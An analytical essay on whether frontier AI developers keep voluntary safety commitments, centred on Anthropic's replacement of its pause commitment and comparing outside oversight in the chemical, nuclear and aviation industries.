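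A race makes the problem worse by raising *G*. A developer that delays for a few months might lose customers, staff and investment that it could not win back. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a similar reason for dropping the pause commitment, saying it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The restraint also weakens if a developer expects the game to end. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale, no premium can keep it honest on that date, since it has no later sales to lose. Customers foresee this and stop trusting the firm in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Promises can still hold if nobody knows the date, though a greater chance that the end is near lowers *δ*. With *δ* at 0.5, the limit in the example falls from 9 to 1, or to 0.3 if others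 discover only three breaches in ten. A developer that expects advanced AI to settle the competition within a few years may care much less about what people will think of it afterwards.

Klein and Leffler point out that a firm that expects to grow needs a smaller price premium to stay honest, because it has more to lose. The leading AI developers have been growing extremely fast, so they have an unusually strong reason to protect their reputations if they expect to still be selling to the same customers in ten years.

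A developer's broken promises also hurt other developers, including any that meant to keep theirs. In Klein and Leffler's model, one firm's cheating hurts the others when buyers cannot tell whose product they have bought. People can tell AI developers apart, but some still generalise from one to all. Thezvi reports that after version 3.0 some observers concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

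### What Anthropic put in writing

No third party determines whether someone has broken a self-enforcing agreement or did so wilfully, as Telser (1987) stresses in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*. The people who relied on the agreement have to decide for themselves. That is why so much of the reaction to version 3.0 was an argument about whether Anthropic had broken its word.

The written evidence that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a promise is fairly strong. The policy called its contents Anthropic's "commitments", and a later edition described it as Anthropic's "first-of-its-kind public commitment", although Anthropic (2023) introduced it as a set of "technical and organizational protocols", which sounds like internal procedure. The 2023 text used the words "we commit to pause", meaning that Anthropic would stop scaling, hold back new models or do both if its models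 advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. The policy also said that Anthropic could revise it.

By version 2 of Anthropic's policy, the emergency provision of 2023 had grown into an escape clause about rivals. In the wording thezvi reproduces, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if a rival at or near a threshold lacked equivalent safeguards and posed "a serious risk to the world". Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger.

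That was still a real restriction, because a rival had to be at the threshold or close to it. Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. METR had similarly proposed in 2023 that a developer in this position tell its employees, board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

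Anthropic replaced the policy without invoking the clause, so it never had to announce that AI had become dangerous. Karnofsky wrote that waiting until Anthropic needed the clause would not obviously have been wrong, but he leaned against it. He also did not think that current systems posed a high catastrophic risk. If he was right about the risk, the announcement would have been premature. Still, the new policy restricts Anthropic less than the old clause did. Anthropic can now reach a dangerous capability first without the safeguards it once said it would need, except in the narrow case where it has a significant lead in automating research.

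### What employees told people

Much of the anger is about what Anthropic's employees said the policy meant. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions "are very clear", quoted the sentence about pausing, and suggested that the critic had not read the policy. He called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Thezvi adds that Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point.

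After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said people were misreading the exchange. He said he had been answering the claim that the text was unclear, and had not said that Anthropic would never change it. He added that these policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which now looked very unlikely, so people should put less weight on them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, did not accept this. He compared it to a website that answers a worry about private messages by pointing to its privacy policy, then amends the policy a week later and hands the messages over. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic kept its policy for more than two years and announced the change openly. But when the critic asked what Anthropic would do, Hubinger answered by quoting its policy. He didn't promise that the policy would stay the same, but he treated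 it as a reliable guide to Anthropic's behaviour.

Habryka also describes private conversations. He says that on more than a dozen occasions Anthropic employees told him that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. By his account, some also said they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not achieve it. (Habryka is the commenter who had warned staff that they would change that standard before they had to meet it.)

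Outsiders can't check these conversations, and Habryka is hardly neutral, since he wants Anthropic to stop scaling altogether. Karnofsky was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who had relied on it. He said people mostly kept citing the Hubinger exchange. But Habryka does not accuse everyone, and says Karnofsky himself was always clear that the policy was a weaker kind of commitment.

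The best support for Habryka comes from Thomas, who works at Anthropic. Thomas thinks the Hubinger quotation is a bad example, but he expects that staff did use the policy to dismiss critics. He thinks much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than version 3.0 does. He says this showed poor judgment and includes himself among those who acted poorly. His account is more convincing than another outsider's would be because he had little to gain from admitting this about his own employer.

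### The belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier

Some of the same people had felt misled before. In Anthropic's early years, many of them believed that it would stay close enough to the frontier of AI capabilities to do useful safety research, but would not advance it. The company now sells some of the most capable models available.

The evidence here comes almost entirely from accounts of conversations. Ruben Bloom, a colleague of Habryka's at LessWrong, recalls employees telling him in 2022 that he should worry less about their working at Anthropic because it "commits to not push the frontier". The pseudonymous writer Gwern has described discussing the matter with Dario Amodei in October 2022. He came away thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only its second-best ones and let others move first. Anthropic employees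 have since said that this was never an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities at the time.

Even Habryka calls the public evidence ambiguous, because most of the evidence is private. The philosopher Robert Long describes the belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier as a strong impression that Anthropic gave and benefited from, though its official position did not strictly imply it. That seems about right, since nobody has produced a written promise that Anthropic broke, and Gwern reports an impression rather than Amodei's exact words. Thezvi nevertheless argues that Anthropic should have known what people believed and did nothing to correct it, even though some were making major life decisions because of it. Thomas thinks that talk of not pushing the frontier did significantly more than the Responsible Scaling Policy to attract people worried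 about safety.

Unwritten assurances are a weakness in relying on reputation. They can bring a developer much of the benefit of being believed, while leaving outsiders unable to prove a breach. In the formula, *V* is real but *p* is close to zero. Developers should get little credit for assurances they won't put in writing.

### Amending a policy and going back on a promise

Mowshowitz concludes from both episodes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He doesn't think this means Anthropic is indifferent to safety. He expects its leaders to do what they think is right when the time comes, and outsiders must decide how far to trust their judgment. He also promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious sacrifice. Developers paused some of their work in August and September 2026, but whether those pauses meet his test depends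 on what the developers gave up.

Thezvi also objects to the word "committed", which Anthropic's staff kept using. Kaplan said that if all its competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic was "committed to doing as well or better". Thomas suggested saying that Anthropic was committed to something "under this policy", while Thezvi preferred "intending". Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is partly in line with his view, since it presents the Roadmap's targets as public goals and not as hard commitments.

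Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, rejects the charge of bad faith. His red lines include a severe or wilful violation of the policy and misleading the public about it, but he says that updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions". Anthropic would violate the present policy if, for example, it knowingly put misleading content in a Risk Report, retaliated against someone who reported a breach, or, without approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, cited rivals' models to justify going ahead. He also denies that Anthropic dropped the old rules because they were burdensome. He objected to them because he thought following them would not have led to good outcomes.

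Telser opened his 1987 chapter with Machiavelli's advice that a ruler may break faith "when the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist". Anthropic's defence has a similar form, although the reasons it gives concern safety rather than its own advantage. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. That is a good reason to change a plan but a weaker one to go back on a promise, because people most need a promise to be kept when circumstances make keeping it harder.

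Hatfield-Dodds's distinction helps outsiders know what conduct to watch for, but it can't settle the dispute, because a developer that can amend its policy at any time can avoid almost any violation by amending first. One critic replied to him that most people had understood the pause commitment as "we won't do this" rather than "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first". That reading was reasonable given the written text and Thomas's admissions, so Anthropic went back on a public promise even though it did not violate its policy.

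The timing counts somewhat against Anthropic. Thomas says that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment in version 2.2. The discussion doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided on the change, and Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved version 3.0 only "very recently". But anyone who took a job at Anthropic in the summer of 2025 because of the pause commitment would have wanted to know about the discussion.

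### Whether to punish an honest revision

Almost nobody in this debate thinks Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it. But he and Mowshowitz still want Anthropic to face consequences. As Mowshowitz puts it, the prospect of people getting angry was the enforcement mechanism, so Anthropic can hardly cite their anger as a further reason to stop making commitments.

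This could punish honesty. Anthropic announced the change before it needed to, explained it at length and took the criticism. Another developer might conclude that it is better to keep a promise on paper and quietly decide that none of its models have crossed the threshold.

The formula gives a rough idea of how severe the penalty for openly revising a promise should be. Suppose that a developer loses 9 if others discover a secret breach, and that they discover three in ten. Its expected loss from a secret breach is then 2.7. If the penalty for an open revision is 2, the developer will keep any promise that it could gain less than 2 by breaking. When the gain is larger, it will revise openly, since it loses less that way than by cheating. If outsiders raise the penalty to 5, the developer will cheat in secret whenever the gain exceeds 2.7. Raising the penalty as far as 2.7 makes promises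 firmer, but raising it further only replaces open revisions with secret breaches. With no penalty, the developer will revise a promise whenever it gains by doing so.

Outsiders should impose a penalty when a developer openly revises a promise, but a smaller one than the expected penalty for secretly breaking it, which depends on how easily they can detect the breach. A developer would struggle to hide the release of a model it had promised to withhold, so a heavy penalty for revising that promise carries little risk of encouraging a secret breach. But when a promise depends on the developer's private judgment about a capability threshold, a lenient finding is hard to detect. Anthropic's pause commitment was of this kind, and Karnofsky has described the pressure inside the company to reach convenient findings. That is a reason to penalize the revision itself fairly lightly. It doesn't excuse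 the years in which employees described the commitment as firmer than it was, since that impression would have been easy to correct earlier.

Penalties can also fall on the wrong company. One reader of thezvi's essay no longer took Anthropic's statements at face value, but was more distressed that critics were punishing it harder than OpenAI, which the reader thought had laughed at the idea of safety. If critics respond only to broken promises, a developer that promises nothing will escape criticism, and other developers will learn to make fewer promises.

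## The case for outside checks whatever the record

People who want outside checks think the threat to a developer's reputation is too weak a safeguard, because the developer controls too much of the process. It knows far more about its models than anyone else, gains from releasing them, writes the standard they must meet, and judges whether they have met it. Good character isn't enough, because even an honest person in that position will tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour.

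Gallagher argues for outside checks in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks developers' safety policies. She objects that the company with the most to gain from a release also decides what "safe enough" means, though she does not accuse anyone at the companies of negligence. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, critics thought the company's safety framework required safeguards that OpenAI said did not apply. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the release.

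### A prediction from 2024

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024 when, as Gallagher recalls, they wrote that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that staying at the frontier requires training runs that cost billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for them will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. A company that starts out caring about safety must therefore behave much like one that cares only about profit, or lose the resources it needs to compete.

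Nineteen months later Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment. The prediction was right about the outcome but less clearly right about the cause, since Karnofsky and even his critic Habryka thought the rules themselves were bad. The word "easily" also looks too strong, given the costly safeguards Anthropic had already built because of the policy.

Some companies do keep expensive voluntary promises, because their staff insist, because customers reward them, or because they can comfortably afford to. The case for outside checks depends only on the claim that nobody can tell in advance which promises will be kept. Even the developer may not know. Some Anthropic employees apparently believed what they told people about the pause commitment.

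### Claims that outsiders can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) sets out what outsiders would need instead of assurances. Its 59 authors included several OpenAI employees, among them Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The paper compares AI with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround it, not because of its publicity about safety. AI developers had published plenty of ethical principles by 2020, but outsiders could seldom tell whether the developers followed them.

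"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposes verifiable claims as a remedy, defining them as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. "Our filters run on every platform where people can use the model" would qualify, but "We take biological risks seriously" would not. An auditor with a full list of Anthropic's platforms and access to their settings could have shown in 2025 that the claim about filters was false, but only if they had thought to ask about the contractors' platforms.

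Of the ten mechanisms that Brundage and colleagues recommend, third-party auditing bears most directly on trust in a developer. Developers have good reasons to keep trade secrets, personal data and dangerous details private, but the same reasons can become excuses for avoiding scrutiny. An auditor can see the private material and tell everyone else whether the developer's claim is accurate. The authors describe four possible arrangements:

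- an independent body with government backing and the power to impose sanctions
- an audit entirely inside government, with several agencies involved
- one or more private expert organisations
- an internal audit, after which the developer publishes some or all of the results

Anthropic's Risk Reports mostly resemble the last of these, which leaves the most to the developer.

Developers could benefit from audits too. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* aims to help a developer verify that its competitors are following best practice. In the formula for self-enforcing promises, an audit raises *p*, the chance that others discover a breach. If it covers rivals as well, it may also lower *G*, the gain from breaking a promise, because a developer has less reason to fear that working carefully will lose it the market to a careless competitor. A developer's own good reputation can't give it this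 assurance about its rivals.

OpenAI said in its summary of the paper that it would be looking to adopt several of the mechanisms. According to the paper, some important claims could not be verified, someone would have to pay for audits, and the auditors would themselves need supervision. The paper proposed private audits as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement for it.

Gallagher adds that an audit is worth little if the standard is weak. She notes that Anthropic met California's SB 53 with a separate framework that is thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with this framework, because the company had designed it to be easy to pass.

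### What chemical companies did without inspectors

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves for much longer, and researchers could measure the results in one of them, the US chemical industry. It set up its Responsible Care programme in 1989, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

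*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme that resembles AI safety frameworks. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members, about 180 firms, to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required continuing reductions in waste, for instance, but each firm decided how large the reductions would be. Firms assessed their own progress once a year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

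Andrew King and Michael Lenox could test the programme because federal law had required plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it on the difference:

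*relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions*

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than expected. Each firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size, and the yearly fall in that average measured the firm's improvement.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and in the main comparison members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a stricter model that controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. However, that estimate was based only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

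A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt more directly with the fact that firms choose whether to join. They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and looked for factors that would make a firm more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were measuring. If local pressure forces a company to clean up its New Jersey plant, for example, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't directly affect its Louisiana plant. This approach works only if cleaner methods don't spread easily between a company's plants, an assumption they checked with statistical tests.

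They found no reduction in pollution per employee that they could attribute to membership on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, was 7–9% higher than that of comparable non-members. Yet anyone judging the programme by its members' record would have called it a success, because their pollution on the same measure fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, while non-members' fell by only 2.6%.

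King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because firms with the same code look alike from outside. This gives poor performers some protection from criticism and less reason to improve. The firms were also defending their shared reputation more than the air and water, and an association can protect a reputation by influencing what people think. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the harm from failed self-regulation often falls on the whole industry, which weakens each firm's reason to do its share.

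The industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme "with third-party verification" (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The findings therefore cover the earlier version of Responsible Care, and by changing it the industry conceded part of the critics' point. The findings also cover only pollution, so members may have done better on matters such as emergency planning. But researchers could test the industry's claims this way only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions. Outsiders have no data on AI developers that is as detailed or as easy to compare across companies.

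### How nuclear operators made peer review work

The American nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran the reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator has belonged to it since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Its teams visit each plant periodically and rate it against standards that often exceed the legal minimum. Many inspectors are experienced staff on loan from other operators. In 2006, INPO borrowed more than 600 such staff for short assignments, including plant visits.

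INPO expects operators to fix the problems its teams find, and checks that they have. If an operator resists, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the operator's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort INPO can suspend the operator's membership, though by 2007 it had never needed to. The reports stay private, although INPO encourages operators to show them to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

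This pressure can be severe. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because of misconduct by its operators. The utility's president resigned the following February, after INPO called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation.

Operators also have a financial reason to listen to INPO. It lets their mutual insurer read its reports, and a plant's rating affects its premium and coverage, according to slides presented at CSIS, a Washington research institute. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, written soon after INPO began work, identified the link with insurers as the key to making INPO effective.

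Operators also pay for each other's accidents. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, whose figures are now old, explains that federal law required each site to carry $300 million of insurance. If an accident cost more, every operator had to contribute up to $95.8 million for each of its plants. Jack Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, calls the arrangement "a suicide pact". A careless operator could cost the others a lot of money, so they had good reason to inspect it properly.

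People disagree about how much the regulator contributed. Claims Journal (2010) credits the involvement of top executives and tough private reviews, and plays down federal authority and penalties. Devanney thinks INPO's inspectors are much better than the NRC's. King and Lenox give more weight to the NRC. Following Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, they describe the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown.

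These views are compatible. The best inspectors may well come from inside an industry, while insurers and a regulator who can close the plant give companies a reason to obey them. Embarrassment in front of other executives apparently wasn't enough to make members comply at the start. According to the CSIS slides, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it gained more authority after senior executives reviewed it.

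INPO's own figures show large improvements. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their former level.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. All operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the regulator and the technology were changing too. A plant that avoids emergency shutdowns also sells more electricity, so safety in this industry was often profitable, but safety and profit conflict when an AI developer has to hold back a finished model.

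*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight, claimed that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that nuclear plant operators said they had made. An outside regulator adds little to self-regulation if it accepts companies' claims without checking them.

### Boeing and delegated certification

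Aviation has had a powerful regulator for decades, but that did not prevent two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software, known as MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests while Boeing paid them. The final report of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a simulator test years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake,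 and considered the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it. The committee also criticised FAA managers for siding with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

Few companies had built airliners for longer than Boeing, and earlier versions of the 737 had been flying for half a century. Passengers could infer little from that record about one new piece of software on the 737 MAX, designed under pressure to match a rival's aircraft. The record probably also made delegating safety checks to Boeing seem safer than it was. Brundage and colleagues, writing while the inquiries were still under way, saw the crashes as a reminder that even strong safety institutions need constant vigilance.

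### The conditions behind INPO's success

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". The outsiders must know enough to judge a firm's performance and be independent enough that members cannot use the penalties against one another. James Ellis, who ran INPO, listed other advantages that nuclear power had. A single accident had transformed the industry. Utilities mostly served separate regions and competed less, their technology was nearly identical, and they had few secrets to protect from each other.

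| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who understand the work | None required | Staff of other operators, plus a federal regulator | A few evaluators, largely with the access developers choose to give |
| Cost of a bad result | Possible expulsion, never used | Higher premiums, pressure on the board, possible shutdown | Mostly reputation |
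| Competition | Ordinary market competition | Limited | Intense |
| Willingness to share methods | Some, through workshops | High | Low on commercially valuable work |
| Who pays for one firm's accident | Mainly that firm, though all suffer in reputation | All operators | Mainly that firm, though all suffer in reputation |

Frontier AI looks much more like the chemical industry than the nuclear industry. Lawmakers could change a few things in the last column by making developers share liability for one another's accidents or giving inspectors a right of access. Making the competition less intense or the methods less secret would probably require restricting the companies far more than INPO restricted utilities. INPO also worked alongside government regulation. Utilities needed federal permission to run a reactor, whereas American developers need no licence to train a model.

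The oil industry faced the same question after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. A presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, studied INPO as a possible model. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's view that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers. But in *Safety is not proprietary*, the commission called for internal reform to accompany government oversight, not replace it.

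### Objections to outside checks

Outside inspectors may not understand what they are inspecting. World Nuclear News reports that the oil commission thought no government body could match private industry's depth of knowledge. The FAA relied on Boeing engineers partly for the same reason. AI developers probably have an even larger knowledge advantage, since they can study their newest models for months before anyone else sees them.

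Inspectors can narrow this gap in expertise by hiring people from the industry, as INPO does, but then they may be too close to the companies they inspect. Olson reports that many AI safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the models they analyse. Sceptics also point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, which has suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator. The lack of expertise is a good reason to let developers run the tests and explain the results, but not to give them the final say. Karnofsky himself would prefer a system in which someone else has it.

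Rules can also go out of date. Gallagher reports the policy writer Dean Ball's argument that SB 53 may be better for not prescribing technical standards. Ball thinks AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best ones, and that technologists should lead. Anthropic has had to keep redefining its own threshold for automated research, and a legislature would almost certainly do worse.

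Gallagher largely accepts this but doesn't think companies should write the rules instead. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the outcomes it wanted and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of checking that developers achieved them. Such a market would need close supervision, because developers would otherwise have an incentive to choose the most lenient body.

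Ball's point also applies much more strongly to some checks than to others. Deciding how much biological knowledge makes a model dangerous requires a technical standard that may soon be obsolete, but no such standard is needed to find out whether a developer has switched on the filters it describes. Many of the claims outsiders most need to check are of this plain factual kind.

The third objection is that AI companies could shape the checks to serve themselves. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, has repeatedly dismissed the push for oversight as an attempt at such "regulatory capture". Olson writes that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Expensive audits could have a similar effect, since a new competitor can't afford the large compliance department that a leading developer can.

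This worry is serious even if developers act in good faith, because those that sincerely believe their own methods are the safest will recommend rules that fit those methods. It counts against checks that leading developers design, pay for or control, but it is hard to use as a defence of leaving those developers alone. Someone who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI would sway a regulator in their own favour has even less reason to let them regulate themselves. King and Lenox wanted independent enforcers partly for this reason.

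So it matters how an inspector gets its money and authority. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen proposes that developers fund evaluators only through an independent nonprofit, and that Congress authorise an industry body with the power to set and enforce standards. The funding proposal would help prevent capture, but the industry body might make capture worse unless smaller developers and outsiders had real power in it. Lawmakers could also apply the heaviest duties only to the most capable models, which would spare most new companies those duties until they reached the frontier.

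Capture can also produce lax rules. The FAA trusted Boeing too much; it did not impose needless requirements on other manufacturers to help Boeing. A regulator that relies on a few developers for its knowledge could easily make the same mistake, so critics of capture have as much reason to watch for weak inspections as for excessive ones.

Some developers think openness would check safety claims better than a regulator would. Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, has argued that open models allow independent scrutiny. Anyone can download, examine and test such a model without permission, so the choice of questions isn't left to a small group of approved evaluators. For claims about what a particular model can do, or how easily people can get round its training, this is an advantage over an audit whose terms the developer has negotiated.

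Still, a model's published weights don't show outsiders whether the company is using a stronger model internally and what it can do, how well the company protects its systems, or whether it ignored a warning. Researchers could have studied a downloaded copy of Claude for years without finding out that the filters were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Publishing weights also creates a risk that an audit does not. If testing reveals a dangerous capability after release, the developer cannot recall the copies, and people who have them can remove the safeguards.

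## How far developers have done what they promised

Researchers have tried to count how often AI developers keep their promises, and watchdog groups have accused some companies of breaking specific rules. The answers vary widely, mostly because people disagree about how to count promises that outsiders can't check and promises that a company rewrote before it had to keep them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

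The most thorough count is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 companies that made the eight commitments. Seven companies made them first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has security practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence.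 The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

Companies scored 52% on average according to the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper, or 53% according to its detailed results. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. That is plausible, because some signatories hardly develop models and had little reason to write about protecting weights. The gap is therefore weak evidence that early signatories take their promises more seriously.

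Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The detailed results give 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has a zero in the text and full marks in the figures.)

Wang and colleagues say a zero means they did not find adequate public evidence, so the zeros don't show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may protect its weights well without describing its defences publicly, since a description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also point out that at least one company met each of the security questions, so other companies could probably disclose more than they do.

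Points can also mislead, because a company earns them through its own documents and nobody checks whether its conduct matches. Fourteen companies scored 100% on watermarking, many because they make no audio or image models to watermark. All 16 got a point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

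The 52% therefore measures how much evidence companies had published that they were keeping their promises. Their actual conduct could be better or worse than that evidence suggests. The figure also doesn't show whether the promises changed anything, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades developers about twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, seven researchers and advocates graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. They used public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Grades range from A+ to F.

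| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | F |
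| Mistral | F | F | F | D- | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The reviewers thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The Index's reviewers gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework, even though Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment. They grade each company against their own standard of good practice, not against the company's promises. By that standard, a detailed framework that has lost its pause commitment can still be better than a thin one that never had one. A company could also keep every promise it made and still get an F because it promised very little. The Index is a useful guide to which companies do more about safety, but it doesn't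 measure how well they keep their promises.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the letter grades. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how a grade was reached or how much the reviewers disagreed. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The four companies that didn't answer took the bottom four places, perhaps because companies that neglect safety also ignore surveys, or because the reviewers had less information about them. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which called for a halt to building superintelligent AI, but a company might refuse to sign it and still be very careful.

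The Future of Life Institute is also an advocate, and says openly that it wants to put "reputational pressure" on developers. It has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers have serious worries about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, according to its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Mistral complained to Axios that the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need.

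A reader who doesn't share the institute's views could reasonably disregard the difference between a grade of C and a D+. The finding about pause commitments is harder to dismiss because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows more clearly than averages over dozens of indicators what a developer does when one of its own rules applies to a model it wants to release.

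OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to protect any model that reaches "High" capability in cybersecurity against theft and against misuse by customers. The company must also have safeguards against misalignment if it uses such a model on a large scale internally.

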